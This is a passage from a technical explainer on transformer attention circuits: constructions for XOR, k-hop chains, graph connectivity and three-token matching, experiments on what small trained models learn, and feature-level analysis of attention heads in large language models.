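| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The other tokens can change a and b by 0.0004 each, which moves the output by at most 0.0008. Two heads can also compute XOR without a feed-forward block, but the earlier construction had to subtract 48 from 49 to get 1. Here no number exceeds 2, and the same two heads work for any function of the two bits because only the feed-forward weights have to change.

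Shin and Matzinger (2025), in *Is logical analysis performed by transformers taking place in self-attention*, build a layer like this for the larger task of identifying the grammatical categories of each word and the word before it. Attention adds twice the previous word's category vector to the current word's, and the feed-forward block has one hidden unit for each ordered pair of categories. Their published biases fail when both words have the same category. The vector then has a single entry of 3, and a unit for a different pair can output 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 when it should output 0. Giving each word its own coordinates, as in the XOR layer, avoids this. The unit for categories A and B is then ReLU(a_A + b_B − 1), which is 1 for that pair and 0 for every other.

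With N categories there are N² pairs, so ten categories need 100 hidden units. The same method would need 2.5 billion for arbitrary pairs from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A small feed-forward block is therefore enough only if the rule for combining the facts is simple or few pairs matter. Shin and Matzinger also construct a layer that does the logical step inside attention, so an analyst can't assume that this step happens in the feed-forward block of a trained model.

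The two components are closely related. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that a hidden unit is equivalent to an attention head of width 1 that attends only to its own position and to an added bias token with value zero. If the unit's input is x, its own position has a score of 0 and a value of x, and the bias token has a score of −x. The head's output is then

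```
x · 1/(1 + exp(−x))
```

This is the activation function SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. For x = 2 the weight is 0.88 and the output is 1.76, and for x = −2 the output is −0.24. A feed-forward block therefore acts like another attention layer, but one that moves no information between positions in the text. Replacing a block with attention heads takes many heads, because each hidden unit needs its own. Many models have four times as many hidden units as embedding dimensions, so a block in a model with d = 768 would become 3,072 heads.

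### When one fact determines where the next one is

Now suppose the input is a selector s and two bits x_1 and x_2, and the answer is x_1 if s is 0 and x_2 if s is 1. One layer can still do this by fetching all three values and choosing afterwards:

```
output = ReLU(x_1 − s) + ReLU(x_2 + s − 1)
```

Suppose the input has a thousand bits and a selector that can point to any of them. A single layer's heads would have to bring all thousand bits to the last position, because the query there doesn't depend on the selector. By the message argument, a small layer can't do this, however large its feed-forward block is. Two layers can do the task with one head each. The first head copies the selector to the last position, and the second head uses it as a query.

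*Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies longer chains with the k-hop task, which applies the induction step k times. Each hop goes from position i to the most recent position, no later than i, whose preceding token equals the token at i. The answer is the token reached after k hops.

Take the sequence "d e c d b c a b a" and start at the last "a", at position 9. The previous "a" is at position 7, so the first hop leads to "b" at position 8. The next three hops lead to "c" at position 6, "d" at position 4 and "e" at position 2, so the four-hop answer is "e".

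Following the chain one hop at a time would take a separate layer for every hop. The construction by Sanford and colleagues is faster because all positions follow their own chains at once. It uses one head per layer:

1. In the first layer, every position copies the token before it.
2. In the second layer, every position finds its one-hop target, as an induction head does, and stores the target's position and token. A positional term in the score favours the most recent match.
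3. In the third layer, every position attends to its stored target and copies the target that is stored there, which is two hops away.
4. The fourth layer does the same with the two-hop targets, which gives four hops.

| Position | Token | Layer 1: previous token | Layer 2: one hop | Layer 3: two hops | Layer 4: four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | e | d | none | none | none |
| 4 | d | c | 2 (e) | none | none |
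| 6 | c | b | 4 (d) | 2 (e) | none |
| 8 | b | a | 6 (c) | 4 (d) | none |
| 9 | a | b | 8 (b) | 6 (c) | 2 (e) |

In the third layer, position 9 attends to position 8 and copies its stored target, position 6. In the fourth, position 9 attends to position 6 and copies the target that the third layer stored there, position 2. Each further layer doubles the number of hops, so five layers cover eight hops and six cover sixteen.

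From the third layer on, the heads find a stored position by its angle on a circle, as in the position arithmetic for induction. With 100 positions, the cosine is 1 for the right position and 0.998 for its neighbours. Multiplying the cosines by 2,500 gives the right position an attention weight of 0.986. With n positions, the gap between the cosines shrinks like 1/n², so a constant embedding dimension is enough if the number of bits grows like log n.

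Sanford and colleagues give the required depth for k hops as 2 + log₂ k, rounded down to a whole number. This is right when k is a power of two, but other values must be rounded up. For three hops, their formula gives three layers, but doubling covers only two hops in three layers. A fourth layer completes the task by attending to the two-hop target and copying its one-hop target.

### What trained models learn

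To test whether training finds such solutions, Sanford and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on random sequences of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. The first token gave the number of hops, from 0 to 16. Each model had four heads per layer and an embedding dimension of 128. These are the error rates, in per cent, at positions that had an answer:

| Layers | 1 hop | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
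|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 14 | 42 | 66 | 74 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 15 | 46 | 71 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 22 | 61 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 41 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 6.2 |

Guessing one of four letters gives an error of 75 per cent. Each additional layer roughly doubled the number of hops the model could follow with low error. The results also support rounding up, since the three-layer model made errors on 4.8 per cent of three-hop questions and the four-layer model on 0.5 per cent.

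The setting favoured shallow models. An embedding of 128 numbers is larger than the 100-token input, so a model could store much of the sequence at one position and process it in the feed-forward blocks. Most hops are also short because there are only four letters. Doubling both the number of heads and the embedding dimension helped about as much as adding one layer, but the wider models had roughly three times as many parameters. When the training set contained only 1,000 or 3,000 sequences, deeper models generalised better than shallow ones.

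### Which lower bounds are proved

Sanford and colleagues show that standard attention needs about log k layers for the k-hop task if a conjecture in distributed computing is true. Nobody has proved this without the conjecture. According to the conjecture, many machines with small memories that exchange messages in rounds need on the order of log N rounds to distinguish a single cycle of N nodes from two separate cycles of N/2 nodes.

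The machines can simulate each attention layer in a constant number of rounds, so a very shallow transformer would give a fast protocol. The k-hop task can also encode the cycle problem. Two hops in a suitable sequence correspond to one step along an edge, so k hops take k/2 steps and return to the starting node if there are two cycles of k/2 nodes, but not if there is one cycle of k nodes. A transformer that solved the k-hop task with far fewer than log k layers would therefore refute the conjecture. The result requires k to grow like a power of n, at most √n, and the product of heads and embedding dimension to grow no faster than k raised to some fixed power below 1.

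Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a bound without any conjecture. An L-layer decoder cannot compose L functions in sequence if

```
H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))
```

This bound was the first such result for any constant number of layers, but it rules out almost nothing at practical sizes. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so ruling out a model with H·d·p = 1,000 requires an input of 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens. The proof relies on the causal mask. The bound doesn't conflict with the doubling construction, because in the k-hop task every hop leads to an earlier position where the model has already followed that position's own chain.

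Unconditional bounds also exist for models that reduce the computation attention needs, either by replacing the attention pattern with a low-rank approximation or by letting each position read only a window of nearby tokens and a few global ones. Sanford and colleagues prove that such models need at least k layers for k hops unless their size grows in proportion to n/k⁶. Doubling therefore depends on full attention between all pairs of positions. This bound, too, is weak for long chains because it divides by k⁶. For ten hops, k⁶ is a million, so even an input of ten million tokens gives n/k⁶ = 10.

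### Connectivity in graphs

Determining whether two nodes of a graph are connected also involves following chains, and here a layer can triple the distance covered. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer with one position per node. Each node's vector initially marks the node itself and its neighbours. The attention score is the dot product of two such vectors, with ReLU in place of softmax, and each layer appends its output to the vector instead of adding it.

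In the path 1–2–3–4, the vector of node 1 marks nodes 1 and 2, and that of node 3 marks nodes 2, 3 and 4. The two vectors overlap at node 2, so node 1 attends to node 3 and receives its vector, which marks node 4. One layer thus extends each vector's reach from one edge to three. The next layer extends it to nine in the same way.

Ye and colleagues prove that L layers can decide connectivity in every graph with a diameter of at most 3^L, but that models with non-negative weights fail on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1. A graph's diameter is the length of the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes. In their experiments, models with two and three layers were at least 99 per cent accurate only for pairs of nodes at most 3^L steps apart. The construction uses large vectors. Each node's vector has 2^(L+1) numbers for every node in the graph, which is 160 numbers for a graph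 of 20 nodes and a model with two layers.

A model with enough layers can still learn the wrong solution. Standard two-layer models trained on random graphs of 20 nodes were almost perfect on new random graphs, but they got almost none right when the graph was two separate chains of ten nodes. The longest path in such a graph has nine edges, so two layers should have been enough. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to training graphs with longer paths, which the model could not solve properly. Training on these graphs encouraged the model to learn a shortcut based on how many neighbours each node had. When training used only graphs within the model's capacity, both the simplified and the standard models learned the general method. When a model fails on long chains, an analyst should check the training data before concluding that the model needs more layers.

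### Shifting the keys

A small change to the architecture can give each key the information about the preceding token that induction otherwise gets from an extra layer. Let each head mix the key at position j with the one at position j − 1:

```
k_j = (1 − λ) W_K x_j + λ W_K x_(j−1)
```

Consider "Ann Lee spoke. Ann", without a start token, and a query-key circuit that gives a score of 8 when two tokens are equal and 0 otherwise. At the last "Ann", the scores for three values of λ are:

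| λ | "Lee" | Each "Ann" | Weight of "Lee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.995 |

With λ = 0.9, one head attends to "Lee" and can copy it. The lower bound for one-layer induction doesn't apply because mixed keys make Alice's part of the attention sums also depend on Bob's tokens.

Olsson and colleagues trained language models in which each attention head learns its own mixture of the current and previous tokens' keys. With this change, one-layer models learned to use repeated patterns, which ordinary one-layer models did not. This is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models failed because they lacked a link between each token and its predecessor, rather than some other benefit of depth.

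The change adds only one number per head, but its use is limited because the offset is always one token. In the k-hop construction, it replaces the first layer, which copies the previous token, but the doubling still needs its own layers.

### Writing out intermediate steps

A model can also follow a chain without more layers by generating the intermediate results as tokens. Each new token becomes part of the input, so the same layer can use it to form the next query. Suppose the input is (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 2), 2, where each pair is a single token containing a key and its value. The pairs define a function. To apply it three times starting from 2, the layer first matches 2 with (2, 1) and outputs 1. It then matches 1 with (1, 0) and outputs 0. Finally, it matches 0 with (0, 2) and outputs the answer, 2.

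This works because each key shares a token with its value. In the shuffled layout where keys and values are in neighbouring tokens, a small layer would fail at the first lookup.

Kolaitis and Sengupta note that intermediate steps make transformers strictly more powerful. For long chains, however, these steps are slower than layers because each must wait for the one before it. Sanford and colleagues prove that a single layer needs at least k intermediate tokens for k hops, unless H·d·p grows in proportion to n/k⁶, and that a number of tokens proportional to k is enough. By comparison, the doubling construction uses six layers for 16 hops. A generated token also carries much less information than a residual-stream vector. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds at most 15.6 bits, whereas a vector of 768 16-bit numbers holds up to 12,288.

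### Comparing three tokens at once

A small single layer cannot solve Match3, the search for three numbers that sum to a multiple of M, and it is not obvious that more layers or written steps would help. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the conjecture that any transformer that solves the related 3-SUM problem must have a total size, across all layers, that grows like a power of n.

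Third-order attention gives every pair of sources its own score. *Poly-attention* (2026) traces the idea to the 2-simplicial attention of Clift and colleagues. Each token has two kinds of key and two kinds of value:

```
s_ijm = Σ_c q_i[c] · k_j[c] · k'_m[c]
out_i = Σ_jm a_ijm (v_j ∘ v'_m)
```

Here c runs over the coordinates, the weights a_ijm come from a softmax over all pairs of sources j and m, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

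To solve Match3, one can represent each number x by the angle θ = 2πx/M. The cosine of three added angles is a sum of four products, each with one factor per token:

```
cos(θ_i + θ_j + θ_m) =   cos θ_i cos θ_j cos θ_m − cos θ_i sin θ_j sin θ_m
                       − sin θ_i cos θ_j sin θ_m − sin θ_i sin θ_j cos θ_m
```

Four coordinates are therefore enough to give the highest score to exactly the triples that sum to a multiple of M. For M = 10 and a scale of 200, the triple 3, 2 and 5 scores 200, and any triple whose sum is not a multiple of 10 scores at most 162. As in the construction for pairs, a resting position with a score between these values can receive the attention when no triple matches.

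Three-way attention takes far more computation than ordinary attention, because a thousand tokens have a billion third-order scores per head instead of a million ordinary ones. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), a survey, describes an approximation that takes nearly linear time if the entries of the queries, keys and values grow more slowly than the cube root of log n, where n is the number of tokens. This condition rules out very sharp attention. For a million tokens the cube root is about 2.4, but a scale of 200 in the Match3 head requires entries of about 5.8 in each of its three factors.

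Strassen attention, which Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues proposed, reduces the cost by building the score for a triple from three pairwise scores:

```
s_ijm = f_i·g_j + g_j·h_m + h_m·f_i
exp(s_ijm) = exp(f_i·g_j) · exp(g_j·h_m) · exp(h_m·f_i)
```

The vectors f, g and h are linear functions of the tokens. Since the exponential splits into three factors, each depending on two positions, one can sum over all triples by multiplying n × n matrices. The fastest known method takes about n^2.37 steps in theory, compared with n³ for listing every triple.

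Pairwise terms are enough for matching triples because

```
−(x + y + z)² = −x² − y² − z² − 2xy − 2yz − 2zx
```

Each term on the right depends on at most two numbers. A triple of whole numbers that sums to 0 has a score of 0, and every other triple scores −1 or less. The numbers 1, 6 and −7 score 0, for example, while 1, 6 and −5 score −4. If the numbers lie between 0 and M − 1, the only multiples of M they can sum to are 0, M and 2M, so three such heads, one for each total, can find all the matches.

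Some evidence suggests that scoring triples helps language models. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) reports that models with 2-simplicial attention had lower loss on reasoning, mathematics and coding problems than ordinary transformers of similar size. For reasoning and coding, their loss also fell faster as the number of parameters grew. These gains don't establish that the models use the new heads to match triples. The paper recommends the method mainly when training text is scarce and describes its code as "still far away from being used in production".

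On long inputs, adding layers takes much less computation than adding third-order heads. Saha and colleagues prove that, under a standard hypothesis about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems, computing L layers of H heads takes essentially L·H·n² time when the embedding dimension is small, so each additional ordinary head adds about n² steps. At 10,000 tokens, one third-order head that scores every triple of tokens takes about as much computation as 10,000 ordinary heads.

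| Task | Binding limit | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two fixed positions | one head's linear read-out | feed-forward block after two heads | one more head and two hidden units |
| arbitrary function of two tokens | linear read-out | feed-forward block | up to one hidden unit per pair of tokens |
| induction | each key describes only its own token | shifted keys, or a second layer | one number per head, or one more layer |
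| k hops | each position to read depends on the last result | more layers | 2 + log₂ k layers in total, rounded up |
| k lookups, with key and value in one token | each query depends on the last result | written intermediate steps | about k tokens, generated one after another |
| connectivity up to distance D | paths longer than one layer can follow | more layers | log₃ D layers, rounded up, with vectors that grow with the graph |
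| Match3 | scores compare only two tokens | third-order attention | about n³ steps per head |
| Match3 | scores compare only two tokens | Strassen attention | about n^2.37 steps per head in theory |

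## Checking which computation a small trained model has learned

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but a trained model may do the same task in another way. For majority, the textbook solution is one head that weights all bits equally, followed by comparing the average with one half. In an informal experiment, researchers trained a single head on majority with one number per token embedding. The model averaged the head's outputs over all positions and compared the result with a threshold. After training on strings of 11 bits, all ten runs were perfect on strings of 301 bits, but none used equal weights. The attention score was about 0.55 between equal bits and −0.55 between different ones, so each position gave each bit that matched its own about three times the weight of each bit that didn't.

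Suppose a 1 has the value +1, a 0 has the value −1, and six of the 11 bits are ones. With equal weights, the average output is 1/11, or 0.091. With the trained scores, the head outputs 0.57 at each 1 and −0.43 at each 0, which averages to 0.113. Both heads give the right answer, the trained one by a slightly larger margin, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

Training can also produce a known construction. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that a trained single layer that classifies points using labelled examples in its prompt comes close to the paper's own construction, which performs one step of normalised gradient descent. The training targets came from ordinary gradient descent, so the layer learned a different algorithm from the one used to generate its targets.

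To find out which computation a small model has learned, an analyst can make these checks in order:

1. Train one-layer and two-layer models on the task, each from several random starting points.
2. Remove single heads or whole attention layers and measure the loss of accuracy.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and remove the longer paths through the model.
4. Test the model on inputs that training did not cover.

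### Comparing one layer with two

If two layers succeed at a task where one fails, the task may need composition. In the k-hop experiments, extra layers helped about as much as the theory predicts, but the same comparison can mislead on Markov chains.

In a first-order Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one. Suppose the symbols are 0 and 1, and each switches to the other with a probability of 0.9. The direct path can represent this rule without attention. Yet Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Markov*, report that single-layer transformers often get stuck predicting each symbol's overall frequency, while deeper models reliably learned the rule. In this example, a stuck model gives both symbols a probability of 0.5, so its best guess is right half the time instead of 90 per cent of the time.

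The longer version of the paper, *Attention with Markov* (2024), traces the problem to weight tying, in which the embedding and unembedding share their weights. With tied weights, the poor solution is a local minimum of the loss whenever the two switching probabilities add to more than 1, as they do here. Without tying, the single-layer model learned the rule, and attention contributed almost nothing to its output. *Local to Global* (2024) studies how the starting weights affect which solution a tied model reaches.

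Training data can cause a similar failure. In one version of the majority experiment, the training strings had even length, and about 22 per cent of them were ties, which the researchers labelled 0. Mean accuracy was 71 per cent with the ties and 96 per cent without them. The task and the model were otherwise the same.

Stopping training too soon can also make a model look weaker than it is. In a Markov chain of order k, the next symbol depends on the last k symbols. If every sequence has its own random rules, the model has to look for earlier copies of those k symbols. Previous experiments suggested that two-layer models need about k heads for this. In *Transformers on Markov data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained models for longer, with only one head per layer. Their two-layer models learned chains of order 4, and their three-layer models learned chains of order 8.

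When the study was published, the known two-layer constructions needed k heads, so theory could not yet explain what the trained model had learned. A later proof showed that two layers with one head each are enough. For attention-only models, the original study proves a lower bound of 1 + log₂(k − 2) layers, rounded up, under an assumption about the attention patterns. This gives four layers for k = 8. The trained three-layer model must therefore have used its normalisation or feed-forward blocks, or attention patterns that the assumption excludes.

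### One head or two for the indirect object

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. This task is called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, performs it with a multi-step circuit that uses several kinds of heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained much smaller models on a fixed template. Each input was a start token, two different names, one of them again, and a separator. At the separator, the model had to output the other name. With six names, there are only 60 such sequences.

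The models had a residual stream of eight numbers and no feed-forward blocks or layer normalisation. Splitting the layer into two heads halved the head width, so the number of parameters stayed the same.

| Model | Prediction at the separator |
|---|---|
| no attention | about 1/6 for each of the six names |
| one layer, one head | about 1/2 for each of the two names in the input |
| one layer, two heads | always the right name |

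In the two-head model, one head attends to the first two names and raises the logits of both. The other attends to the unrepeated name and to the repetition, and it mainly raises the right name's logit and lowers the wrong one's. If the first head added 3 to both logits, and the second added 3 to the right name's and subtracted 3 from the wrong one's, the logits would be 6 and 0. The actual division is less clean because the second head also changes the sum of the two logits somewhat.

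Adhikari concludes that a single head cannot do the task. That describes the trained model correctly, but suitable weights for one head do exist. Number the names from 1 to 6, and let a and b be the first two names in the input and s the repeated one. The answer is then the name with number a + b − s, which one head can find as follows:

| Source | Exponential of its score | Effect on the logit of name c at full attention |
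|---|---|---|
| start token | 1 | −100c² |
| name m in the first or second place | m | +200c |
| name m as the repetition | m | −200c |
| separator | 1 | 0 |

Token embeddings determine the scores of the names, and position vectors determine their values. The head adds

```
100 · (2c(a + b − s) − c²) / (a + b + s + 2)
```

to the logit of name c, and this is largest at c = a + b − s. If the names are 2 and 5 and the input repeats 5, the logits of names 1, 2 and 3 are 21.4, 28.6 and 21.4, and those of the other names are lower. The one-head failure is therefore evidence about training and not about what one head can represent.

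### Removing heads and layers

A model may leave some of its layers unused. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models to sort 16 different whole numbers. The models had one head per layer, feed-forward blocks and no position vectors. One attention layer is enough for this task, since producing each output token only requires finding the next larger number in the input.

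The researchers compared models that all sorted perfectly at the training length. When they removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly, while the others got almost no sequence right. Removing the first attention layer made every model fail. The researchers call the first group's solution single-stage and the second group's two-stage.

The starting weights determined which solution a model learned, so a single training run would have shown only one of the solutions. With 128 possible numbers and a starting scale of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 models were two-stage. All of them were two-stage when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none were when the first layer's scale was raised to 0.012.

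Removing a component shows whether the tested model depends on it, but another model might not need it. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained 20 one-layer models with two heads, each wide enough to sort alone. Removing even the less important head made every model lose most of its accuracy, so training had spread the sorting across both heads.

The results of removing heads also depend on whether the remaining heads can adjust. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, compare two earlier studies that seem to disagree. When researchers in one study disabled single heads and left the rest unchanged, the most important heads usually had no readable attention pattern. In the other, researchers retrained the model while reducing its number of heads, and most of the surviving heads had recognisable functions. Retraining comes closer to showing what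 the task needs, but the surviving heads may no longer do what they did in the original model.

### Freezing patterns and removing longer paths

Removing a head removes both its direct effect on the logits and its effect through later heads. To separate these effects, Elhage and colleagues sort paths by order, the number of heads whose output-value circuits a path goes through. The direct path has order 0, a single head has order 1, and a virtual head made from two heads has order 2. Their algorithm for testing virtual heads works at any depth. The first run with frozen attention patterns leaves only the direct path. Each later run adds the head outputs saved in the previous run, which allows paths through one more head. The drop in loss between consecutive runs is the marginal effect of the newly added order.

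Suppose a model has three layers with one head each, and its residual stream is a single number that starts at 1. Each head attends only to its own position, and the heads multiply what they read by 1, 2 and 3. In a normal run, the stream goes from 1 to 2, then to 6 and finally to 24. The algorithm gives:

| Run | Heads add | Saved for the next run | Final stream | Highest order included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
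| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 12 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 12 | 1, 4, 18 | 18 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 18 | 1, 4, 18 | 24 | 3 |

In run 2, for example, the third head's input is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and its saved output is 12. The increases of 6, 11 and 6 are the contributions of the paths through one, two and three heads, respectively. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 380,160 paths through exactly three heads, but one additional run is enough to measure their combined effect.

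In a real model, the loss is nonlinear in the residual stream, so the effect of one order of terms depends on which others are already present. Freezing the attention patterns also preserves the benefits of Q- and K-composition, so those need a separate test.

Adhikari tested each kind of composition separately in a two-layer model with one head per layer. He subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy on the indirect-object task fell by about 100 per cent without Q-composition, 93 per cent without V-composition and 27 per cent without K-composition. The value path therefore matters almost as much as the query path, although Adhikari writes in his abstract that the model composes mainly through query-key interactions. The results are also evidence that a model may rely on composition for a task that one layer can do.

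### Inputs that training did not cover

Among the models that sorted equally well at the training length, the two-stage models of Gatmiry and colleagues usually continued to sort well on longer lists, while the single-stage models failed because the numbers in longer lists are closer together. If a list contains 16 different numbers from 1 to 256, neighbouring numbers in the sorted list are about 15 apart on average. With 128 numbers, they are only 2 apart.

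Single-stage models have trouble with small gaps even on short lists. After training on lists of 32 numbers, they found the right next number 89 per cent of the time when the list was a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, while two-stage models were always right. Such runs almost never occur in random lists of this length, so ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem.

The attention patterns suggest why. At the training length, a single-stage model gives a weight above 0.04 to about 3.6 tokens, and the later parts of the model must then select from these. Each layer of a two-stage model concentrates on about 1.5 tokens. In many two-stage models, the first layer handles small gaps and the second large ones. The first layer can also give the second an approximate upper limit for the next number. When the researchers forced the first head to attend to a number larger than the current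 one, the second head usually attended to a number between the two.

Adding a layer can make a model generalise worse. When the task was to find only the smallest number in a list, one-layer models generalised better to longer lists than two-layer models, which had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum. This happens more often in long lists. In sorting, adding a second head to the same layer also prevented the failure on long lists, so that failure was not a general limit of one layer.

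Every training batch for the indirect-object models contained all 60 sequences the template allows, so their perfect accuracy doesn't show whether they would generalise to new combinations of names. One of the two heads attends mostly by position, and its pattern hardly changed when Adhikari gave every name the same embedding. So inserting a word before the names might well break the circuit, but he did not test other sequence lengths or sentence structures.

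### When several heads share one pattern

Superposition usually means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Anthropic's researchers extended the idea to attention heads after finding models that spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads. If a layer could hold many more patterns than it has heads this way, studying one head at a time would miss most of them.

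The objection to their original example is that it needs only a copying head and a negative copying head. In the two-head solution for the "keep" phrases, one head makes the ending more likely and the other cancels that increase unless "keep" is present. Each head performs one simple operation, however many phrases there are. The patterns looked compressed only because the analysts had counted skip-trigrams. The Anthropic team later drew a similar conclusion and compared the two heads to simple features that together form a more complex one.

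The same objection applies to the two-head model that identifies a pair of signal tokens between 1 and 4. A single head of width 4 can handle all ten pairs by attending equally to the two signal tokens. Each token adds 3 to the pair that contains it twice and 2 to every other pair that contains it, apart from a common scale:

| Possible answer | Input 3 and 4 | Input 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
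| 3 and 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 and 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |

The trained model divided the work between its two heads, even when each was wide enough to solve the task alone. The heads do share a computation, but this does not show that the layer stores more features than it has room for. One of the researchers behind the work later accepted this distinction. Two heads of width 1 also solved the task, although the simple one-head solution is not available at that width.

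### What a single component can reveal

Wen and colleagues studied how much one can learn about a model by inspecting a single attention pattern or weight matrix. They trained two-layer models with one head per layer to predict brackets of two types, nested at most four deep. After "[()", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "]". An easily readable solution would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket.

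All the models were at least 97 per cent accurate on data like the training data, but most did not have this pattern. The researchers measured the difference between two patterns by summing the squared differences between their weights. On one test string, second-layer patterns from 40 starting points differed by 2.20 on average with position vectors and 2.27 without them. Randomly generated patterns differed by 2.85.

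Many attention patterns work because a matched pair of brackets should not affect what comes next. In "[()", if "(" writes +1 to a coordinate, ")" writes −1 to the same one, and the head attends equally to all positions, the pair cancels and only the information about "[" remains. Layer normalisation then removes the effect of the string's length. More generally, the two brackets of a pair can cancel if the difference between their attention scores is the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. Wen and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for perfect prediction at every length, under some technical assumptions and provided that the first layer supplies only each bracket's type and depth. Equal attention satisfies the condition, although its pattern contains no information about the brackets.

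A readable attention pattern can also be misleading. In a one-layer model that learned to copy its input, the head attended only to closing brackets. The model can copy without attention, because the residual stream already contains the token at each position.

One theorem about weight matrices applies to a large transformer with random weights. For any one of its matrices, there are very likely two ways to prune the transformer, by setting some of its weights to zero, so that the results approximate two different models but the chosen matrix is the same in both. One then cannot tell from that matrix alone which function the model computes. The theorem concerns pruned random networks, so it doesn't establish how often training produces such cases.

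These results rule out a general method that infers a model's algorithm from one component alone. As Wen and colleagues state, it may still be possible to work out a particular model's circuit from all its parts together. Some patterns are also more likely than others in practice. When they fixed the first layer so that it supplied only type and depth in a simple form, the average difference between second-layer patterns fell from over 2 to 0.24.

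The cancellation condition also led to a test of the whole model. Adding a balanced group of brackets to the start of a string should not change the later predictions. Wen and colleagues penalised such changes during training, and the resulting models were more accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length.

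## Applying the two circuits to large language models

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied an attention head in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that tends to attend between places that don't belong together. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. A table of tokens could not explain this weight. The researchers traced it partly to an earlier head, which had copied information about Zambia from another word to the position of "a". In a deep model, the vector at a position can hold information about many tokens, so an analyst has to describe both circuits by what the vectors contain.

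### From token tables to feature tables

Researchers usually break a residual-stream vector down with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to write each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

```
x = Σ_k z_k f_k + b + ε
```

The directions f_k are called features, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "first name". The activation z_k measures how strongly feature k is present, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Since the attention score is linear in each of its two vectors, it expands into pairs of features:

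```
s_ij = Σ_k Σ_l z_k(i) z_l(j) · (f_kᵀ W_QK f_l) + terms with b and ε
```

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out this expansion. The coefficient in brackets depends only on the weights, while the activations depend on the text. The coefficients form a table like the vocabulary table of a one-layer model, with features in place of tokens. The entries f_lᵀ W_OV f_k form the corresponding table for the output-value circuit. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* applies this idea to a layer about halfway through Google's Gemma 2. A dictionary of about 16,000 features gives a table with over 250 million entries. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses pairs of input features to write rules that replace skip-trigrams.

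Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give a case with two clear pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a "Mary" feature at the destination interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at the source. Separately, a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle interacts with the same kind of feature at the source. Suppose the coefficients and activations are:

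| Destination feature | "token after Mary" (activation 2) | "name of aunt or uncle" (activation 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (activation 2) | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| "name of aunt or uncle" (activation 1) | 0 | 2 |

The four terms are 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6, 2 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, 0, and 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 3. The researchers also found that the constant part of the query raises the scores of names in general. If this adds 0.6, the score of "Sue" is 9.9.

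A query-key circuit of rank 1 could not produce this table. In a table of rank 1, the two diagonal entries have the same product as the two cross terms. The diagonal entries here are 1.5 and 2, so the cross terms would have to multiply to 3. Kamath and colleagues found no strong cross terms, so the circuit combines at least two independent comparisons.

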